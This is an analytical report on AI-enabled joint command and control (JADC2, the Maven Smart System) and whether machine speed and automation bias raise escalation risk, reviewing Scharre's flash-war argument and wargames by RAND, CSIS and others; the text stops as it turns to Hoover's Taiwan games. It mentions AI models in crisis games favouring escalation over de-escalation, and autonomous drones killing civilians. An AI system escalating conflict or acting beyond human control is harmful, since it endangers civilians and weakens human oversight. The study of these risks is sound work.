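# Escalation, machine speed and automation bias in AI-enabled JADC2

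## JADC2, the time from sensor to shooter, and kinds of escalation

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US armed services. An Air Force drone could find a target and an Army battery could fire on it, without staff transferring the data by hand between the two services' computers. "Command and control" is the military's term for a commander's authority over forces and the means of exercising it. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon set out the idea in 2019. In 2023 it added a C for "Combined" to the front of the name to signal that US forces fight alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). CJADC2 is the official name in late 2026, though many writers still use JADC2.

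*Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes JADC2 as a concept to guide spending on many separate systems. Each service runs its own project: the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, the Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. The early slogan was "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. A Pentagon document of October 2024 instead lists 12 functions, including tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies. GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon had no way to steer the services' investments towards these goals or to measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, could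 not explain how their own projects fitted in. GAO made three recommendations, and its page for the report still lists all three as open.

### Where JADC2 stands in late 2026

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 in February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). The Maven Smart System, commercial software built by Palantir, has since become central to the effort. US commands use it to fuse data, propose targets and manage strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in drone and satellite imagery.

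On 9 March 2026 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes the memo. Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give accounts to authorised staff (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

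Growth in accounts is easier to document than progress in connecting forces. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official gave no direct answer when reporters asked in August how far integration across the commands had come. The Army plans to field its new command network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and ExecutiveGov reports that it has neither a full schedule nor a total cost. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump told federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the new name does not mark a technical milestone. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm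 in November who was directing the Maven programme.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose that an enemy has parked a truck-mounted missile launcher under trees near a coast. A strike on it goes roughly like this:

1. Detect. A drone or satellite records images of the area. Analysts used to search such footage by eye; image-recognition software now marks objects that look like launchers.

2. Identify. Staff have to establish that the object really is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy and exactly where it is. They check the image against other intelligence. GAO found that much of this is still "swivel chair" work, in which an analyst reads data off several screens and retypes it into yet another system. Software that fuses the data removes the retyping.

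3. Choose a weapon. Someone has to match the target to an aircraft, ship or battery that is in range and free. In an Air Force test in July 2025, software copied each tasking order and drew up a ranked list of suitable weapons, often with reasons, from which the operator chose, a participant told DefenseScoop.

4. Approve. A commander with the authority to order the strike decides whether to do so. The law of war requires the commander to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and to take feasible precautions. This step remains a human decision.

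5. Fire. The order goes to the crew, who launch. A better network delivers the order sooner, but it cannot make the missile fly faster.

6. Assess. Another sensor looks at the result, and the commander decides whether to strike again. Software can speed up the search through the new images.

The sensor-to-shooter timeline runs from the first step to the fifth, including the time a person takes to approve. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, Army captain McGiffin (2024) divides the same sequence into sensing, communicating, processing, deciding and acting, and expects AI to save time mainly in communicating and processing. In the launcher example, those savings would come in the second and third steps and in the hand-offs between all five steps.

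Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, a 2026 chapter from a Pentagon-run research centre in Hawaii, argues that software influences even the approval step, because it determines which targets rank high and which options look feasible before the commander decides. A commander who sees one launcher at the top of a list, with a weapon already paired to it, faces a narrower question than one who sees the raw reports.

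### How much time AI saves

The best recent figures come from the Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which military staff and software teams solve the same kind of simulated battle problem. In DASH-2, held in July 2025, staff using traditional methods wrote three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the AI was roughly 400 times faster per plan, but added that not all of its plans would have worked. According to the official account from the U.S. Department of War, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than any commander could read.

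The software scored better in DASH-3, later in 2025. People took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 percent of them viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent, according to Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison somewhat favours the machines, since it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers entered its effects by hand. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Still, the cut from around 19 minutes to less than one is too large for these reservations to explain.

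Both experiments timed planning, which is mostly the third step, rather than a real strike from detection to firing. The "400 times faster" figure therefore does not apply to the whole sensor-to-shooter timeline.

The Army's public figures give the number of targets processed per day rather than the time taken for each. The targeting team of its XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials told GAO that with advanced AI they might reach 5,000. Spread over 24 hours, that would be an increase from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds. Many people can work in parallel, so the interval is not the time available to check each target, but the staff would have to grow about ninetyfold to keep that time constant. Operations have already gone well past 55 targets a day. Harper reported that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping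 US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day across the whole campaign.

Faster planning is also likely to put pressure on commanders to decide faster, because their thinking time becomes a larger share of the delay. Five minutes of thought adds about a quarter to the total when planning takes 19 minutes, but accounts for most of the delay when planning takes one minute. The Pentagon does not have to shorten those five minutes. A Canadian officer who took part in DASH-3 hoped that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare", and a commander could use the minutes saved in planning to examine the target more carefully. Whether commanders do that or fire sooner depends on orders, training and how threatened they feel.

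### Why the Pentagon wants speed

The usual justification goes back to the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle called the OODA loop. A fighter pilot sees another aircraft (observe), works out what it is and what it might do (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide) and carries it out (act), then starts again because the situation has changed. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage because, by the time the slower side acts, it is responding to a situation that no longer exists. The Pentagon's JADC2 strategy uses a three-part version, "sense, make sense, act".

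Modern weapons have made the argument for speed more urgent. Long-range missiles let a defender hit ships and bases from far away, so McGiffin regards any delay between the steps of a decision as a serious weakness. A truck-mounted launcher can also drive away before a slow staff orders a strike. Watson describes Chinese military writers who also want AI in their command systems so that their forces can act before an opponent organizes a response.

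Boyd's logic suits a war that has already begun, when a commander wants the enemy confused and a step behind. But in a confrontation that neither side wants to become a war, a confused rival is dangerous, because each government needs the other to understand what it is doing and to have time to back down.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Analysts sort it by what the side that caused it intended.

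Deliberate escalation is a step a government takes knowing it raises the stakes. For example, a state losing at sea might bomb ports on the enemy's mainland, aware that the enemy will treat this as a wider war.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes the other two kinds, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In inadvertent escalation, one side does what it intended but crosses a line, in the other side's view, that it did not mean to cross. For example, a navy might jam a satellite to hide its ships, and a rival that also relies on the satellite for warning of a nuclear attack might take the jamming for the start of a nuclear strike. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a misidentified target. A crew might, for instance, sink a civilian ferry that software has labeled a missile boat.

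The distinction matters for JADC2 because better data helps prevent some kinds of escalation more than others. A more accurate picture should reduce mistakes such as sinking a ferry. It helps much less in cases like the jammed satellite, where the facts were right and the mistake was in judging how another government would interpret them.

Crisis stability is the degree to which rivals can avoid war without either feeling pressed to strike first. Watson draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's concern that if each side fears waiting will leave it more vulnerable, both have a reason to attack early, even when neither wanted a war. Watson imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific in which an AI system detects unusual fleet movements and reports them as possible preparations for a missile launch. Other software moves missile defences and draws up options for a first strike. Within minutes the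 country's leaders have a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, but they still cannot be sure what the movements mean.

This scenario does not prove anything about how leaders would behave. The opposite argument is also possible, because a government that trusts its sensors to warn it, and its forces to survive and respond, can wait. Speed may therefore calm a crisis when it protects a state's own forces, but it makes the crisis worse when it threatens to destroy a rival's forces before they can respond. JADC2 offers both kinds of speed, and a rival cannot easily tell which one it faces.

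### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the machine can propose actions, but a person must approve each one. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. For example, a ship's gun might fire at incoming missiles automatically while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the decision once the system is running.

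JADC2's targeting software mostly belongs to the first group. It is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that sharing a picture of the battlefield and commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things", and that as a programme of record Maven might move from sharing the picture to commanding forces. Units would then target directly from the software instead of passing its suggestions to people for review.

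A person's place in the loop also affects what can go wrong. A supervisor on the loop may be too slow to stop a machine. If both sides rely on such machines, the result could be a flash war, in which automated systems escalate against each other before people can intervene. A commander in the loop can refuse every strike but may approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Faster software could worsen either problem, and the two need different remedies. The question to settle is whether shortening the steps of a strike makes deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation more likely.

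## The argument that machine speed could cause a flash war

The best-known argument that faster machines could turn a clash into a war comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he compared automated forces to the trading programs that can crash a stock market within minutes, and warned of a military equivalent, the flash war.

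### "Battlefield singularity" and "hyperwar"

The same article mentions a "battlefield singularity", a term from Chinese military writing. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college predicted that combat would speed up until the human brain could no longer cope and had to "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), which has a preface by Scharre, describes this line of thought. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, quotes Chen's passage in full.

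The American parallel to Chen's term is "hyperwar", which John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, used in a naval magazine in 2017. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) uses the word for conflict so automated that people control few of the decisions. Hyperwar is roughly the kind of fighting that would lie beyond the threshold Chen describes.

Chen does not speak for the whole Chinese military. CNA (2021), a US research organisation, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and found that most writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level. Kania adds that Chinese commanders tend to keep authority at the top. That habit might lead them to trust software over their subordinates, or make them unwilling to delegate to either.

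### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with US markets already falling, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. As prices dropped, many traders' systems shut down, which left fewer buyers. The result was a crash that nobody had programmed. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, puts the fall at a trillion dollars within minutes.

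The Chicago exchange's software helped to end the crash by halting trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied, and most shares were back near their earlier levels within about 20 minutes. Regulators later extended the use of such "circuit breakers". US exchanges now pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far too quickly, and halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. An exchange can impose these pauses because every trade passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules.

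### Scharre's four premises

Scharre developed the argument further in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It rests on four premises:

1. A side that decides faster than its rival gains an advantage.
2. That advantage pushes militaries to take people out of the loop.
3. Opposing automated systems will interact in ways that neither side could test beforehand.
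4. War has no circuit breaker.

If all four conditions hold, a small clash could grow into a large one before anyone can intervene. As of late 2026, JADC2 clearly meets only the first.

### 1. The faster side gains an advantage

The advantage of speed is clearest in a direct engagement. A warship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and a defence that takes longer fails. Scharre also quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster.

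Speed may matter much less in a campaign than in a duel. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and human judgment, and that war often lacks both. Georgia Tech's summary of their paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. In the example of the missile launcher under the trees, the images are data, and the conclusion that they show a launcher is a prediction. Whether destroying it is worth the risk of a wider war is a judgment, and software that finds launchers faster does not make that judgment. The 2026 war with Iran fits this argument. AI helped US forces strike targets at a high rate, yet Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power.

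This is a good reason to doubt that speed wins wars. But Scharre's argument can still work if commanders believe that speed gives them an advantage, and the Pentagon plainly does. Scharre (2026) notes that its AI strategy of January 2026 emphasised speed, and faster decisions are the main purpose of JADC2. Military operations are still far slower than trading on a stock exchange, though. In the December interview, Scharre said that the Army needed hours to turn satellite images of a target into useful data for its artillery, and might get this down to minutes.

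### 2. The pressure takes people out of the loop

Navies have had automatic modes for air and missile defence since at least the 1980s, because people cannot react in time. Scharre expects machine control to spread to whole fronts, with people directing the fight like coaches on the sidelines.

Jamming, as well as speed, creates pressure to automate weapons. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, so they can still reach the target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which the drones were entirely beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three civilians.

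Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, give a reason to think that people will have to stay in command. They argue that command needs abduction, or finding the best explanation for a few ambiguous facts, whereas machine learning works by induction, or generalising from many past cases. A commander who sees a rival's fleet leave port has to decide whether this is an exercise, a bluff or an attack, and past cases may not be enough to tell. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power will not make machine learning capable of abduction.

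That conclusion looks too strong, at least for planning a battle. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, the best AI tool produced viable plans far more often than people did. The experiment did not test strategic command, where the argument is stronger. Even there, the argument shows only that machines would command badly, not that governments would refrain from using them, so it does not answer Work's question about an enemy whose machines decide badly.

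Armed forces' own reluctance to remove people from decisions is a better reason to question the argument. Senior US officers generally want people in the loop, according to Scharre, although official policy does not require it. Many also value the kind of human doubt that led the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to dismiss a false missile warning in 1983.

JADC2 does not meet this premise for strikes, because a person still approves them, but it comes closer than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. One theme of Hunter and Bowen's interview with the podcast Angry Planet was that targeting is a command decision. If so, software that ranks targets and pairs them with weapons already does part of a commander's job.

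### 3. Opposing systems interact in ways neither side could test

A military can test its software against its own guess at the enemy's software, but the enemy will not share the actual software. Scharre worries that automated systems often fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that a clever enemy will look for such situations. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which applies the flash-war argument to decision systems as well as weapons, points out that the 2010 crash happened in a tightly regulated market, and a battlefield is much harder to predict.

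However, engineers can put limits on their own code without seeing the enemy's. Automated air defences have also existed for about 40 years without causing a flash war, but that record offers limited reassurance. Crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat, and Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. These systems also fire at incoming missiles, which is much less likely to trigger an automated response than striking targets that software chose on enemy territory would be.

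People stand between JADC2's targeting software and a rival's, so the two systems do not exchange fire on their own. A feedback loop can still run through people. In the Cold War the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a computer program to warn of a surprise American attack. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to send in alarming reports, so the program worked from bad data, and Johnson writes that it heightened the Kremlin's fear of a US first strike. That loop did not run at machine speed or involve computer-controlled weapons. Faster software on both sides could speed up such a loop even with people still in it.

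### 4. War has no circuit breaker

Johnson notes that no authority can enforce shared fail-safes on states, as a regulator can in a market. A pause in fighting may also help one side more than the other, for instance by letting it reload, so the side with the advantage has a reason to refuse.

Distance acts as a partial circuit breaker by slowing attacks. Scharre accepts that AI will not make missiles or aircraft much faster. A missile might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles several hours and a ground invasion at least days. That leaves little time for diplomacy, but leaders can telephone each other and order their forces to stop. Cyberattacks involve no such delays. Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and Scharre expects cyber attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner than armies do. A flash war in the strict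 sense is therefore most plausible between computer networks, or between weapons at very short range.

A government can also build a circuit breaker into its own forces without anyone else's consent. JADC2 already has one, the requirement that a commander approve each strike, but it works only if the commander takes time to think and is willing to say no.

### Speed and the strength of each reply

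The phrase "flash war" conflates two things that a simple hypothetical example can separate. Suppose two automated forces take turns responding to each other, and each response is *g* times as strong as the action before it. After *n* responses, the latest is *g*ⁿ times as strong as the first action.

Suppose each reply is 1.5 times as strong as the action before it (*g* = 1.5) and a reply comes every six seconds. The tenth reply comes after one minute and is about 58 times as strong as the first action (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7). If each reply took a day, the tenth would be just as strong, but leaders would have had ten days to stop the exchange.

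If *g* = 0.8, the tenth reply is about a tenth as strong as the first action, and the exchange dies out whether the replies come every six seconds or every day. The rules for responding determine whether the exchange grows, but faster replies leave people less time to intervene.

The two sides may follow different rules. If one replies at 1.5 times the strength of each attack and the other at 0.6 times, every pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the exchange shrinks. One side's restraint can be enough to cause this, although that side takes heavier blows than it gives. Real fighting doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because weapons run out and a single hit on a sensitive target, such as a radar that warns of nuclear attack, may matter more than a hundred others.

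An exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, is relevant to this kind of one-sided restraint. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes its scenario as a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sends an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deploy large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. Existing rules are poorly suited to such craft. Some require a lookout on board, for example, and others cover only vessels with crews.

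The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejects or breaks them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, gave three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway, so it gives up little by adopting them. A public declaration puts pressure on China to do the same. And even if Chinese craft behave dangerously, American ones will not add to the confusion. These conclusions rest on expert opinion rather than data on how crises unfold, and the rules mainly address collisions and accidents. They would do less to restrain a government that wanted its machines to retaliate forcefully.

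### How soon Scharre expects it

In his 2023 book, Scharre thought that war would probably not slip out of human control for decades. In December 2025, he expected more drones and perhaps isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, small swarms after 15 to 20 years, and something like a battlefield singularity only after 30 or 40 years.

Scharre's 2026 writing concerns nearer-term developments. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that over the next few years militaries will adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. In June, Scharre wrote that drones would soon act with more autonomy and closer coordination, but neither forecast gives a new date for the singularity.

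The early stages may, however, be arriving sooner than Scharre expected. The attack on Zaporizhzhia came less than seven months after the interview. He expected a long wait mainly because militaries adopt new methods slowly, held back by bureaucracy and officers' attachment to their traditional roles. A major war could quickly weaken those obstacles, so his estimate of 30 or 40 years is best read as a guess about how fast military institutions will change rather than how fast the technology will develop.

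### Escalation while people still approve each strike

Some routes to escalation do not depend on a battlefield singularity. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird describes four ways autonomous weapons could worsen a confrontation between the United States and Russia. One requires machines that misread an enemy's restraint as a chance to attack. The other three depend on how fast and how far a military can strike, so they could plausibly apply to JADC2 too, although Laird was not writing about it.

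A government that fears a sudden, crippling attack has a reason to strike first. Its fear depends on how many of its forces the enemy could destroy in the opening hours, so knowing that an American officer approved each shot would not reassure it. In the interview, Scharre doubted that any state could disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once. But the rival may still feel vulnerable. Scharre thinks China's nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American advances in drones, satellites and other technology.

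Combat can also move faster than diplomacy. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would hit hundreds more targets in the day a government might take to agree on a ceasefire offer. Human approval of each strike does not solve this, because many officers can approve strikes in parallel while a country has only one head of government. Laird warns that moving faster than an enemy can decide is far riskier against a nuclear power than against a country like Iraq. A nuclear power's leaders need time to notice a signal of restraint and answer it.

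Laird thought policymakers should perhaps worry most about the remaining route, inadvertent escalation. Conventional strikes can look like an attack on nuclear forces when both kinds of force use the same radars and command networks. He imagines NATO swarms attacking Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, around 2030. NATO means only to drive back an invasion, but Moscow sees the start of a campaign against the networks its nuclear forces rely on, and considers using those forces while it still can. This could happen without autonomous weapons or mistaken targets. According to Laird, Russia already sees American precision weapons this way. JADC2 would add to the danger mainly by letting US forces hit more of these shared targets in less time.

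### The link to nuclear command

The Pentagon also plans to integrate its own nuclear command, control and communications with JADC2. This is one of five lines of effort in the unclassified summary of its JADC2 strategy, published in March 2022.

JADC2 is not a plan to let software launch nuclear weapons. Scharre described human control over their use as official Pentagon policy, and President Biden and China's President Xi agreed on the same principle. Better data could help in a crisis if it gave leaders more ways to check a warning of attack.

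Connecting JADC2 to nuclear command and control could still expose the United States to the Kaliningrad problem in reverse. An enemy would have good reason to attack the networks behind JADC2 to slow American conventional strikes. If those networks also carried nuclear warnings or orders, officials in Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The danger depends on how much equipment the two systems share, which is not clear from the stated aim of integrating them.

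## What wargames show about AI and escalation

Crises in which two nuclear powers both use military AI are rare. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan was probably the first, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). Much of the evidence on AI and escalation therefore comes from wargames, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, says a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario.

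### RAND's game of 2020

The best-known wargame on AI and escalation comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by lead author Yuna Huh Wong, Burgess Laird and seven others. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely losses or risk look too high. Until now, people have tried to persuade other people. The report examines what changes when machines make some of the decisions, faster than people can.

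The scenario was a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies, including Japan and South Korea. All of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, gives the moves in order:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. Chinese carriers were not very modern, so the attack had little effect.

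2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to run fully autonomously. China only watched.

3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.

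5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths of the game.

6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and US fleets around the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The game stopped there, but the US side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

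### Who decides and who is in danger

RAND explained the outcome by looking at whether people or machines make the decisions, and which of them are on the battlefield. The safest combination is when people decide and machines are on the battlefield, because people can stop to reconsider and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than a death does. The most dangerous is when machines decide and people are on the battlefield, because a machine may do something unforeseen before anyone can intervene, and the enemy's reply then kills someone.

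In Fukuda's account, Japan and the United States mostly resembled the safe combination and China the dangerous one. The safer approach had a drawback, because the allies spent much of the game reacting while China chose when to escalate.

The comparison is plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it because the two sides also differed in their aims and players. Any of these differences could explain why China escalated more. The side that relied on human decisions was also the first to kill anyone. JADC2 falls between the two extremes, because people approve its strikes but many of the ships and aircraft it connects have crews.

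### Did speed cause the escalation?

RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but it does not name the event. Fukuda attributes the escalation to other causes: the Americans did not understand the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk because nobody would die. That fits the definition of inadvertent escalation but does not require machine speed.

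Both versions could be right. Within one of the moves, machines may have acted too fast for people, for instance when China shot down the anti-submarine aircraft. But blockades and submarine hunts usually take days, and the same sequence could have happened with slower machines. The ships' autonomous missile defences, which could react fastest, provoked no response.

To isolate the effect of speed, RAND would have had to run the same crisis many times and slow the machines down in half of the games. RAND called its report exploratory, and a single game can still be useful for that. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights the players had not thought of. For example, the one-ship blockade shows one way that a machine's plan could confuse a rival, though it doesn't show how often that would happen.

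### Misread signals

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. If a navy moves a destroyer 50 miles back from a disputed island, an official who heard the rival's president give a conciliatory speech that morning might see an offer to talk, while software that tracks only ships and weapons might classify the move as a shift to a safer firing position. Futurism quotes Schneider, who has tested AI models in crisis games, as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

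In the clearest misunderstanding in RAND's game, though, people failed to understand a move that a machine had directed. In another game, *Artificial Instinct* (2024) from George Mason University's National Security Institute, a team playing China faced one US National Security Council led by AI and another led by people. When the AI-led council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, the China team attacked Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. It backed down against the human-led council, which seemed readier to fight. The China team apparently understood the AI's restraint and took advantage of it. However, the players were Americans, and real Chinese leaders might have reacted differently.

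Some expert players in an experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubted that software would mistake every movement for an attack. They argued that algorithms would mostly estimate probabilities. Wars are rare and extra surveillance flights are common, so a system trained on past cases should usually treat more flights as routine. This is a fair point about a general forecasting tool, but it is less reassuring about a system designed to warn of surprise attack, because its designers may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real attack.

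### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on a wargame experiment held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned the extent of Purple's AI. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent each round, whatever the players did.

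In the first round, each player chose three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how forceful their choices were. Both looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory.

The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion. It varied what players knew about a rival's AI but not the speed of decisions. Both groups faced a rival that had AI, so the experiment could not show how people would behave towards a rival without it. With only 29 players, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference. Even in the first round, the group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four in the other group, which hints at such a difference.

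In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. Players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about its AI leaned towards decision-support systems, partly to slow the crisis down, while the others leaned towards weapons. This difference was not statistically significant either. Some players who did not know about Purple's AI feared that cutting its communications would make bad algorithms worse, because the software would be using old data.

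Players' responses differed significantly in the third round, after Purple struck Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. Those who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, hoping to leave a way out, while those who did not know chose harder conventional strikes, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

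One significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold is about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). Still, the third round is most relevant to JADC2. It suggests that secrecy about what the network can do might lead a rival to attack more forcefully once fighting has begun.

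### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Better evidence exists for one half of RAND's comparison, the effect of having people in danger. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died, but the scenario was otherwise identical.

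None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes on Katunia, but all three that lost a crew did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while an officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

Seven teams is a very small sample, but all the teams in the crewed group struck and none of the others did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment had a one in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. In a separate survey, 158 US military officers similarly chose milder responses, on average, to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

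Real events have followed the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Drones could still worsen a crisis by making attacks more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may shoot down drones more often if they expect little retaliation. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed craft led within a few moves to the sinking of a crewed submarine. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that autonomous weapons may also make starting a war more attractive, for example by lowering its economic cost.

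People made all the decisions in Lin-Greenberg's games and would have flown the drones by remote control. The results therefore show how danger to people affects retaliation, but not what happens when machines make the decisions.

### Schneider's Taiwan games

Schneider's games at Hoover address that question more directly. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked participants how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 experts in 48 teams, who advised the US president as Chinese militia boats crowded around an American carrier group.

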